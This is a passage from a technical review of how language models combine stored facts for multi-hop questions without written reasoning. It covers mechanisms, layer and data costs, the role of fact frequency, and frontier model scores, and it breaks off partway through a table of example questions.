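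Wang and colleagues explain the shift by how much the model has to store. It can memorise every answer, or it can keep one copy of each fact in the lower layers for the first hop and another in the upper layers for the second:

- memorising: 40,000 facts + 273,600 answers = 313,600 items
- looking up twice: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 items

Training slowly shifts the model toward the more efficient solution, partly because of weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights. The efficiency gain grows with the number of two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts while keeping the ratio the same didn't speed up the shift. Larger models needed fewer training steps but showed the same overall pattern.

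The same account explains the zero, since a second copy of a fact that appears only on its own would save nothing.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. It can look up both ages in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, this model succeeded even with facts it had seen only on their own. This supports the view that the two-hop model fails because it lacks a second copy of each fact, not because it is generally unable to use such facts.

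By this calculation, Balesni and colleagues' data offered little advantage in learning a general method. For the 450 training chains, a model could memorise 450 two-hop answers or store second copies of 450 birthplaces, so looking up twice did not reduce the amount to memorise. In the main experiments, the models also saw the data only once. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low, but add that the ratio in ordinary pretraining text may be too low as well. Longer training might not have been enough, because the facts in their test questions had never appeared in any combination.

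### The identity bridge

Models can also learn to answer two-hop questions without seeing any two-hop examples. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small transformers on single facts plus one trivial task, repeating the bridge entity. In the marriage example, the model would receive "Hay" and output "Hay". Without this task, nothing in the training data requires the model to treat "Hay" the answer and "Hay" the input as the same thing. Balesni and colleagues had suggested that this kind of mismatch caused their own negative result.

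Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer model in which each input token adds its own list of scores to the possible outputs:

output scores = scores from token 1 + scores from token 2 + …

The repetition task and the second fact give "Hay" high scores for both "Hay" and "Showing". The first fact requires "Russ" to have a high score for "Hay". Training tends to find the simplest table of scores that fits the data, so it partly reuses the pattern for "Hay" in the row for "Russ". This also raises the score of "Russ" for "Showing", although the two never appeared together. The word for "birthplace" raises the scores of all cities, and "Showing" ends up with the highest score. Lin and colleagues prove that this works in their simplified model and that it fails without the repetition task. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting, where the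 repetition task makes the model represent the first entity and the bridge alike.

Lin and colleagues call this solution a shortcut because the model links Russ directly to Showing. The link is less useful if Russ has a spouse, a boss and a friend from different cities, because associating him with those cities doesn't determine which one to give. Consistent with this, models of three modern designs were almost perfect when each first entity had one relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the loss. These changes also made the model's representation of "Russ's spouse" more like that of "Hay", which is closer to a real first hop.

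The revised paper is more cautious than the first version, *Identity Bridge*, which presented the method as resolving the compositionality gap.

The shortcut also complicates the use of invented facts as a test. A model that answers correctly about facts from separate documents must have combined them somehow, but it may have done so during training by building a direct link. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the model looked up two facts in sequence when it received the question.

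Lin and colleagues looked for such links in pretrained language models after fine-tuning them on single facts. They used prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". When the models had learned to answer a two-hop question, they also gave the author's birthplace a higher probability than before on the matching prompt. This is consistent with a direct link, but a model might instead treat the odd prompt as referring to the author and then look up the birthplace in two steps.

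A missing identity bridge also probably doesn't fully explain Balesni and colleagues' negative result. Lin and colleagues found that pretraining teaches models to repeat tokens, and names such as "Hay" and "Showing" are ordinary English words, so Llama 3 could presumably repeat them before the experiment began.

### Why do natural facts work better?

The most likely reason is that the model has already used many natural facts as second hops during pretraining. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use facts this way when it knows a fact and then reads a statement that follows from it. For example, a model that knows where a politician lives can use that fact to better predict a later statement about which language people in the politician's city speak.

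The researchers tested this idea with made-up words. In the training data, 80 invented people each "dax" a city and "wug" an animal, and the city always determines the animal. The researchers then taught the model the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could work out their animals. It did much better if the original training had presented the cities before the animals, or mixed the two, than if all the animals had come first. The model had learned the training statements in every case, so the order affected whether it could use them for new people.

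The link between cities and animals was also invented, yet the model could apply it to new people. On average, four people in the training data shared each city, so the training data applied each link several times. But in Balesni and colleagues' data, each bridge belonged to a single chain. It therefore seems to matter more whether training used the second fact in other combinations than whether the fact was invented.

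A natural bridge entity also appears in many more contexts. A model's training data covers Tokyo's language, food, history and residents, but it includes only two facts about Hay. The model may never have formed a representation of Hay general enough to link those facts.

A fact can also be hard for a model to use if the training text doesn't vary its wording enough. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised invented biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered almost no questions about people who weren't included in its question training. Accuracy on these questions improved when the pretraining text described the same people in more varied ways. Too little variety can't be the main problem in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, because they used 30 wordings and their models could answer the single-fact questions.

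Natural facts also differ in how usable they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" facts, which a model can only recall. How easily a simple linear formula could read a fact from the model's vectors before fine-tuning was a better predictor of the fact's later usefulness than recall was. The study tested statistical inferences instead of two-hop questions, but a similar difference could help explain the wide variation around the 20% average.

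### Which kind of fact better predicts a deployed model?

Tests with natural facts are the better guide for questions about public knowledge, because deployed models learned most of those facts in pretraining. Owain Evans, a co-author of *The Two-Hop Curse*, now recommends starting with the newer natural-fact results, which include the two-hop and three-hop successes in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Evans (2026) calls these results "a notable update on past work" in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*. Balesni and colleagues' tests on pairs of invented facts used 2024 models and brief fine-tuning, so they don't show that newer models would fail in the same way.

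Experiments on invented facts are a better guide to what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on new information. Suppose a company trains a model on one document that names a project's manager and another that gives the manager's office. The model may be able to state both facts but fail to say where the project's manager works without written reasoning. It is more likely to succeed if the second fact is public knowledge, such as which country a well-known city is in. Letting the model write out the manager's name first, or putting both documents in the prompt, should be more reliable than fine-tuning alone.

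## What does each further step cost in layers and training data?

Each further hop requires another lookup in the weights, which can't start until the previous one finishes, so the number of layers limits the length of the chain. In controlled experiments, however, a lack of training examples limited models before the number of layers did. One 12-layer model scored 6% on four-hop questions after training on a million of them and 100% after training on two million.

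### A budget of layers

Suppose a model with *L* layers spends *a* layers reading the names in the question, *c* layers on each lookup and *b* layers turning the answer into a token. The longest chain it can follow is then:

*k* = (*L* − *a* − *b*) / *c*, rounded down

The table applies this to the layer counts of the three Llama 3 models, with invented values of 4 for both *a* and *b*. A lookup always takes 8 layers in the middle column and a quarter of the model's layers in the last column.

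| Layers in the model | Longest chain, 8 layers per lookup | Longest chain, a quarter of the layers per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 hops | 3 hops |
| 80 | 9 hops | 3 hops |
| 126 | 14 hops | 3 hops |

Extra layers may not let a model combine a longer chain of facts, because deeper models seem to spread each lookup over more layers. In Patchscopes readings, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 9 in the 32-layer Llama 3 and at about layer 27 in the 80-layer version.

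*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier studies that reached similar conclusions. In one, the second half of a model's layers changed its vectors much less than the first half did, and the researchers found no sign that models used later layers to combine results on multi-hop questions. Another found that the share of depth models use does not differ systematically between small and large models. These studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, so they could have missed a lookup that happens at a single token. One of them also used MQuAKE, whose questions models can often answer by shortcut.

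Longer chains are also harder because the facts must be stored in the order they are used, from earlier layers to later ones. If a model kept each fact at one random depth, two facts would be in the right order half the time, three facts a sixth of the time and four facts one time in 24. Keeping copies of each fact at several depths avoids the problem but uses more parameters with every step.

*Opening the Black Box* calls layer depth the primary bottleneck for implicit reasoning. That description fits a model that looks up one fact after another, but a transformer can follow some chains in far fewer layers.

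### Following a chain written in the prompt

When the prompt states every link, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. The method is called pointer doubling. Suppose a prompt lists who manages whom in a company, starting at the top: person 9 manages person 8, person 8 manages person 7, and so on down to person 1. Each fact has its own place in the prompt, and attention lets the model work on all of them at once:

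| Layer | Stored at person 1's place | Stored at person 5's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | person 2 (1 step up) | person 6 (1 step up) |
| 2 | person 3 (2 steps up) | person 7 (2 steps up) |
| 3 | person 5 (4 steps up) | person 9 (4 steps up) |
| 4 | person 9 (8 steps up) | |

In layer 4, the model copies the information at person 5's position to person 1's position. That information is already about someone four steps further up the chain from person 5. Each layer doubles the distance covered, so eight steps take four layers instead of eight.

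*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a task on strings of letters. One hop means finding the nearest earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second leads to "c". A transformer can make *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry forward a limited memory, need either *k* layers or very long vectors.

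Sanford and colleagues found that small transformers learn the same solution in training. They trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove a similar result for deciding whether a network of points contains a path from one point to another. Once the model has computed which pairs are connected by paths of up to four links, it can find those connected by up to eight by looking for a shared midpoint. With suitable weights, a 32-layer transformer can solve the problem for any network of up to 128 points, but the proof doesn't show that an ordinary model learns to do this. The construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for a network of *n* points,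 or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

### Why doubling may not work for facts in the weights

Doubling requires the model to work on the middle of the chain before it has followed the start. The question "Where was the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' born?" doesn't name Stevie Wonder or his mother. The model must identify Wonder before it can look up his mother, so it can't work on the later steps in advance.

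The model could instead store the birthplace of every person's mother as a single fact, which would let it answer the question with two lookups instead of three. But a model that stores 20 relations for each person would have to store 400 two-step facts (20 × 20) or 8,000 three-step facts per person to cover every combination. A model can memorise the most common of these compound facts, but not all of them.

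Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, work out these costs for *N* entities with *R* relations each. The table gives the size of a model that can answer every *k*-hop question, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Layers | Vector length | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup per layer | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *N* × *R* |
| Every chain stored with its first entity | *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* + *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* |
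| Written steps | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

With a million entities, 20 relations and three hops, the first method needs MLPs about 20 million wide in every layer. The second needs vectors of about 160,000 numbers, while a typical 8-billion-parameter model has vectors of 4,096. If the model writes out its steps, vectors of about 400 numbers are enough, because it can fetch a new set of facts each time it writes a name.

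Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if the vectors of a model without written steps are too short to hold the chains, its weights must hold more information. Their proof sets a minimum for the model's size, but it doesn't show that *k* hops need *k* layers.

Doubling can still work when some of the facts are stored in the weights. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study chains that alternate between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. For example, the prompt might include the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model must supply the fact that quarterbacks play football. A chain with *k* links of each kind needs only log₂ *k* + 1 layers. In this task, the prompt has a token for every entity at every stage, so the first layer can do all the stored lookups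 at once and each later layer can double the number of links combined. The obstacle to doubling in the "Superstition" question is therefore that the prompt doesn't name the people in the middle of the chain.

Nobody seems to have proved that ordinary models need one more group of layers for each such hop. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, come closest, with this lower bound:

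*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *p* is the number of bits in each stored number, *d* is the vector length and *H* is the number of attention heads, the parallel units within each attention part. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on the starting entity. It also relies on the relations coming before that entity in the question, which forces the model to pass a compressed summary of them to the last few tokens. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (*d* = 768, *H* = 12), the divisor is about 1.2 million. The bound would therefore require a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops, so it isn't useful for chains of three or four. The evidence that extra hops require more layers at those lengths comes from experiments.

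### How many examples each hop needs

Yao and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on invented people linked by relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". The training text stated every single fact and included a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used other questions of the same length. The researchers increased the number of training questions in steps and counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%:

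| | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations: two hops | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Three hops | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Four hops | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 500 people, 20 relations: two hops | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three hops | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four hops | 16 million | 2 million | 13% |

Each further hop multiplied the number of questions needed by 4 or 5 with 10 relations and by 10 with 20 relations. The true requirements may be somewhat lower, since the researchers tried only a few amounts of data and didn't try smaller two-hop sets. Three chain lengths are too few to establish exponential growth on their own.

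A further experiment supports the exponential explanation. Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question. That left 400 combinations of relations, as many as in the ordinary two-hop task, and the model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions instead of 2 million. Both versions had four hops, so most of the training data was needed because of the number of combinations, which grows by a factor of *R* with each hop.

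The model needs far less training data when it starts with easier questions. When the researchers introduced two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. With the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was 232,000, about a ninth of the original 2 million. The model seems to build the lookup for each hop on those it has already learned. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly.

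Wang and colleagues prove a related result for their alternating chains. Methods that learn by making many small corrections, roughly as gradient descent does, need a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with *k* if training includes only the longest chains. Adding shorter chains makes the growth much slower. In their theory, this works even when the model trains on all the lengths together, a more favorable result than Yao and colleagues found. The theory covers a simplified transformer whose prompt contains half of the facts, so it may not apply when all the facts are stored in the weights.

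### How many layers each hop needs

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers on the smaller dataset, giving each task enough training questions for a 12-layer model to learn it:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Models needed three layers to score above 90% on two hops, four layers for three hops and five for four hops, or about one extra layer per hop. The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary.

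Measurements inside the 12-layer model are consistent with this. The researchers replaced the model's vector at one layer with the vector from a question with a different person at one point in the chain. Changing the first person mattered mostly in layer 1, changing the second mattered in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in deeper layers. This small model therefore looked up the people one after another and didn't use doubling.

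Making the model larger did not reduce the amount of training data it needed. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller dataset with versions of GPT-2 that had more layers and up to 770 million parameters. These models still needed 20,000 questions for three hops and 80,000 for four. With 40,000 four-hop questions, the smallest model reached 9% accuracy and the largest reached 11%. Starting from a GPT-2 that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text didn't reduce the number of questions needed either.

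These experiments made the task easier by using the same facts in the training questions as in the test questions, but in different combinations. In the experiments on separately taught facts, models failed when they had seen the second fact only on its own, no matter how long they trained.

### When a larger model does worse

A larger model can do worse if it trains for too long on limited data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on networks of facts with some links missing. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should infer that A is C's grandfather. In the test, the model saw the first person and the relation and had to choose the right answer from ten options.

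One of the networks was real, with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. Larger models always did better on the training facts. After long training, results on the missing facts improved with model size up to a point and then got worse, because the larger models had overfitted, memorising the training facts at the expense of the general rules. Stopping training earlier let larger models match the best smaller one.

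This risk is probably smaller in ordinary pretraining, where a language model is typically trained on most of its text only a few times. At the batch size used here, 10,000 training steps pass over the real network about 33 times.

The researchers also looked for the smallest model that reaches the best possible result on a given network. They found that its size grows roughly in line with a quantity they call graph search entropy:

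*H*(*G*) = *N*ₑ × (log λ + *H*ʳ)

*N*ₑ is the number of entities. The part in brackets measures how unpredictable each step of a random walk through the network is. Log λ covers the next entity, and *H*ʳ covers the relation that leads to it. Each extra bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, which is about 0.008 bits per parameter. A network of 50,000 entities with 20 bits each would therefore need a model of about 124 million parameters.

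Models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which is 250 times the figure for inference. Wang and colleagues warn that the two figures measure different things, so inference doesn't necessarily take 250 times as many parameters as storage. Their task also differs from a two-hop question, because the model has to work out which pair of relations makes someone a grandfather. Since the study doesn't report results by chain length, the law can't show what a third hop would require. It does suggest that the training facts set the best achievable score, and that parameters beyond the minimum needed to reach that score don't raise it.

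### Two hops after a trillion tokens

Ordinary web text seems to teach multi-hop reasoning slowly, even when the prompt contains all the facts. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters each, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. One test gave the birth years of three people and then named three more, each described only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt was about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would score 33%.

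Almost every model scored close to 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. In a similar test where the answer was a directly stated birth year, the models scored at least 99% without the extra text, and the transformers also scored at least 99% with it.

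A shortage of layers can't easily explain this failure. The 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers, and Sanford and colleagues' small transformers needed only three to learn to make two hops through a prompt. Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to the training data and recommends including simple reasoning examples starting early in pretraining.

The result applies to models that were only pretrained. The recent open models that Detkov and colleagues tested didn't have this difficulty with facts in the prompt. Those models are much larger and had far more training, including training on reasoning, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the difference.

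### Which limit explains the drop at three hops?

A shortage of training examples is the most likely reason that models, including frontier models, do much worse at three hops than at two. Text that combines three facts without naming the intermediate entities is probably much rarer than text that does so with two, while 100 relations can form a million triples but only 10,000 pairs. Many of these combinations make no sense, such as the capital of a person's birth year, and real facts follow patterns that invented ones lack, so models should need less training data than in Yao and colleagues' experiments. But they would still have to learn the third lookup from fewer examples per combination.

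This explanation fits the large gain that Yu, Xing and colleagues got on four-fact questions from further training, since they added no layers or parameters to their model.

Depth is harder to rule out as a limit on the number of hops in large models than in small ones. Four layers were enough for three hops in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but their model had to store only a few thousand facts, and each name was a single token. If a large model uses a quarter of its layers for each lookup, a third hop would leave few layers to spare. More training might also teach a model to finish each lookup in fewer layers.

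Widening a model is the least promising way to lengthen the chains it can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal compared width with depth by training transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, where each result depends on the one before. According to their fitted lines, a model with 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers can handle about 23 steps. Doubling the vector length raises this to about 30, while quadrupling the number of layers raises it to about 313, although both changes roughly quadruple the parameters in the layers. But that task needs no stored facts. When a model stores facts in its weights, width also provides room for the extra copies of those facts that later lookups need, so a wider model may still gain something if it learns from its training text to use the copies.

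A direct test would train large models that differ only in their number of layers, or only in how many three-hop statements they read. No published experiment has done this at the scale of a frontier model. Running the same layers repeatedly, as in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), adds depth without adding parameters, which makes it easier to separate the effect of depth from that of storage.

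## Does it matter how common the facts are?

Models are much more likely to recall common facts than rare ones. Researchers know much less about whether common facts are also easier to combine once a model can recall both. Experiments with invented facts suggest that training text has to use the second fact in a chain in combination with other facts, and that repeating it alone is not enough.

### How often must a fact appear before a model recalls it?

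Models are more likely to recall facts that appear in more training documents, but there is no fixed number of appearances at which a model learns a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a trivia question and its answer, for thousands of questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around 10 such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. In a sample checked by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so 10,000 documents might state the fact about 3,000 times.

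People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already missed most of them.

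*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. Its dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about single facts. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a much stronger version of GPT-3 scored only 19%.

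Kandpal and colleagues found that performance on rare facts improved steadily but slowly with model size, following the logarithm of the parameter count. Extending this trend, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts, nearly six million times as many as it had. That estimate assumes the same kind of training, but later models have learned from far more text.

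Smith and colleagues have since put model size and frequency into one formula, fitted to the accuracy of the scholarly references that models produce from memory:

accuracy = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In a straight-line approximation, ten times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and ten times as much literature raised it by about 0.08 across families. By that rough comparison, a model ten times larger makes up for having about 600 times less literature on a topic.

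How often a fact appears in training predicts average recall better than it predicts whether a model will recall a particular fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between frequency and recall appears early in training and then strengthens. But *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over intervals of 20,000 training steps and found that models learned some facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

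### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

In the strongest recent models, popularity affects recall much more than storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that comes before it in the article. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the fact by asking for its subject. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

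| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without written reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with written reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

These figures suggest how much rarity could lower accuracy on a two-hop question before the model tries to combine the facts. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro stores and recalls about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If recalling one fact were independent of recalling the other, the model would recall both facts for 71% of popular pairs and 36% of rare pairs. The real losses should be smaller, because a two-hop question uses each fact in only one direction.

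Written reasoning raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points, even though each question needed only one fact. So when written reasoning helps with a two-hop question about rare facts, some of the benefit may come from recalling each fact better rather than from combining the facts more easily. Researchers can control for this by also testing the single facts without written reasoning.

Popularity affects some current models more than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both had a recall of 47% for the most popular group and 34% to 35% for the least popular. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% in every group.

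### Three kinds of frequency

A two-hop question involves several frequencies. For the question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", they are:

- **First entity:** how often the training text mentions "Superstition".
- **Bridge entity:** how often it mentions Stevie Wonder.
- **Each fact:** how often it states that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and how often it states that his mother is Lula.

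A fact can be rare even when the entity it describes is famous. Stevie Wonder is famous, but few documents name his mother. For recall, the frequency of the fact seems to matter most. Kandpal and colleagues looked separately at questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Among these, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned the entity or the answer alone. Fame probably helps recall mainly because people write down more facts about famous entities.

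There seems to be no published study that relates success on latent two-hop questions to all these frequencies at once. Such a study could take the questions for which a model knows both facts and fit a regression like this:

log-odds of a correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log *F*(*e*₁) + *b*₂ log *F*(*e*₂) + *b*₃ log *F*(*e*₁, *e*₂) + *b*₄ log *F*(*e*₂, *e*₃) + *b*₅ log *F*(*e*₁, *e*₃)

*F* is the number of training documents that mention an entity or a pair of entities, plus one to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The last term controls for shortcuts between the first entity and the answer. The study would also need to control for the type of bridge, because countries are much easier bridges than years.

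Yang, Kassner and colleagues collected some of the necessary data by indexing all the training text of OLMo 7B. They found 110 usable questions for which the model learned both facts at some point in training and the first entity never appeared with the answer. The model answered 13 of these correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. Thirteen successes are too few to separate the effects of five frequencies.

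### Does frequency still matter once a model knows both facts?

Models seem able to combine facts even when the first entity is rare. The SOCRATES filter probably removes most of the famous first entities, but the best models still did well when the bridge was a country.

Tests with famous first entities are harder to interpret because they leave more room for shortcuts. For 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found at least one document in a public corpus that contained both the first entity and the answer. But filtering out such pairs also leaves a test with rarer facts, so if composability drops on the filtered test, part of the drop could come from the rarer facts rather than the loss of shortcuts.

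Models can fail to combine facts even when the bridge entity is common. A recent year such as 1988 probably appears in more documents than the names of many countries, yet the models of 2024 rarely combined facts when the bridge entity was a year. Li cites research in which popular knowledge suppressed related but less popular knowledge. If the same happens inside a two-hop question, the well-known facts about Stevie Wonder could keep a model from recalling his mother's name.

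*ShadowBench* (2026) offers some evidence that popular entities are easier for models to use when the prompt hides their names. This advantage grew with model size, and frontier models did better on popular entities in every category. But models also know more about popular entities, so the advantage may come from recall.

The clearest evidence concerns the second fact. Zhang and colleagues found that small transformers eventually learn to use a fact seen only on its own as the first hop, but not as the second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that training on questions that use a fact as the first hop doesn't make it usable as the second either. Among the facts that did appear second, models learned to combine the more frequent ones earlier in training.

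The total number of times a fact appears may therefore be the wrong measure for the second hop. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* supports this with its invented people, whose biographies each appeared in five versions. The effect of adding two-hop statements depended on whether they named the bridge entity. These are the results on two-hop questions about people who were in the added statements but not in the later question training:

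| Statements added to the pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Combined facts, with the bridge entity named | 2% |
| Combined facts, with the bridge entity unnamed | 54% |

A sentence that names someone's friend and then gives the friend's birthday repeats both facts, but the model can predict the birthday from the name that precedes it. If the sentence leaves out the name, the model has to work out who the friend is. Even these two-hop statements didn't help with three-hop questions, where accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%.

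Frequency might also help by changing how a model stores a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that when the subjects and objects of a relation appear together more often, a simple linear formula is more likely to recover the object from the model's vectors. The research on "active" and "inert" facts found that facts a linear formula can read are also more useful for later inferences. So among the facts a model can already recall, common ones might be easier to combine, but nobody seems to have tested this on two-hop questions.

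### A test with more familiar facts

One small test on frontier models gave opposite results for two of them. The author of the January 2026 question set made an easier version from facts that seemed more salient, meaning more likely to come to mind. It kept only two kinds of second hop: which US state was the *n*th to join the union, and which element has a given atomic number. It left out award winners, for example, and first hops about the number of seats in a state's legislature. Both models received filler tokens before answering:

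| | Original two-hop questions | More salient facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 53% |

The author suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro lost an advantage when the questions about award winners were removed, because it recalls those facts much better than Claude Opus 4 does. The examples in the prompt also changed, and Gemini 3 Pro behaved somewhat erratically in these tests, so the seven-point fall may be unrelated to the change in facts.

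Claude Opus 4's gain of 21 points is harder to dismiss. Missing facts may not explain it either, because the closely related Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. If Opus 4 knew the facts about as well, its gain came mostly from being better at combining the salient ones. However, the author judged salience by intuition instead of counting documents, and the easier version also changed which relations the questions used. For example, an element's atomic number may be easy to work with because it is common, or because tables of elements list it so regularly.

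The choice of questions reduced the gap between the two models from 29 points to one. Suppose that 40% of the original questions were salient and that each model scored the same on those as on the easier version. Claude Opus 4 would then have scored about 17% on the other questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 65%. Someone who saw only the easier version would conclude that the models were about equally good.

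### How the mix of facts can hide the effect of size

The same thing can happen when researchers compare a small model with a large one. In this invented example, both models know every single fact, so any difference comes from combining them. The percentages are the share of pairs each model combines correctly:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 80% | 80% |
| Moderately common facts | 20% | 60% |
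| Rare facts | 0% | 0% |

Three researchers each write a test of 100 questions. Each takes 80 questions from one group and 10 from each of the others:

| Main group in the test | Small model | Large model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Moderately common facts | 24% | 56% | 32 points |
| Rare facts | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

For example, the small model's 66% in the first row comes from 64 correct answers on common facts and 2 on moderately common ones. With only 100 questions, a gain of 4 points could easily be noise. Two of the researchers would probably report that size makes no clear difference, while the third would report a large effect. Reporting the results separately for each level of frequency would help, but comparing the models only on facts that both know wouldn't, because here both models know all the facts.

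The S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to recall has the same property. Its slope is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is accuracy, so improvements are largest when a model is right about half the time and small near 0% or 100%. Nobody has established that combining facts follows the same curve. If it does, the largest gains from size will shift to rarer facts as models improve, and accuracy on a fixed set of questions will rise slowly, then rapidly, then level off.

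Differences in how common the facts are could also help explain why model size mattered less on SOCRATES than in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, but the overall scores can't show how much.

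## How have successive frontier models scored since 2020?

Without writing out steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions in one fixed set, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Both results come from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt posted in January 2026. The series only goes back to GPT-4, released in 2023. Earlier researchers gave GPT-3 different questions and scored it differently, so its results aren't directly comparable.

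### How the questions work

Greenblatt's questions chain together facts about numbers, US states, chemical elements and prize winners. Most start with something that has a whole number as its answer, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which a composer died or the number of representatives a state has in Congress. That number leads to another fact, such as which state was the *n*th to join the union or who won a prize in the year 1900 + *n*. One of the four-hop questions works like this:

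| Hop | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the atomic number of magnesium? | 12 |
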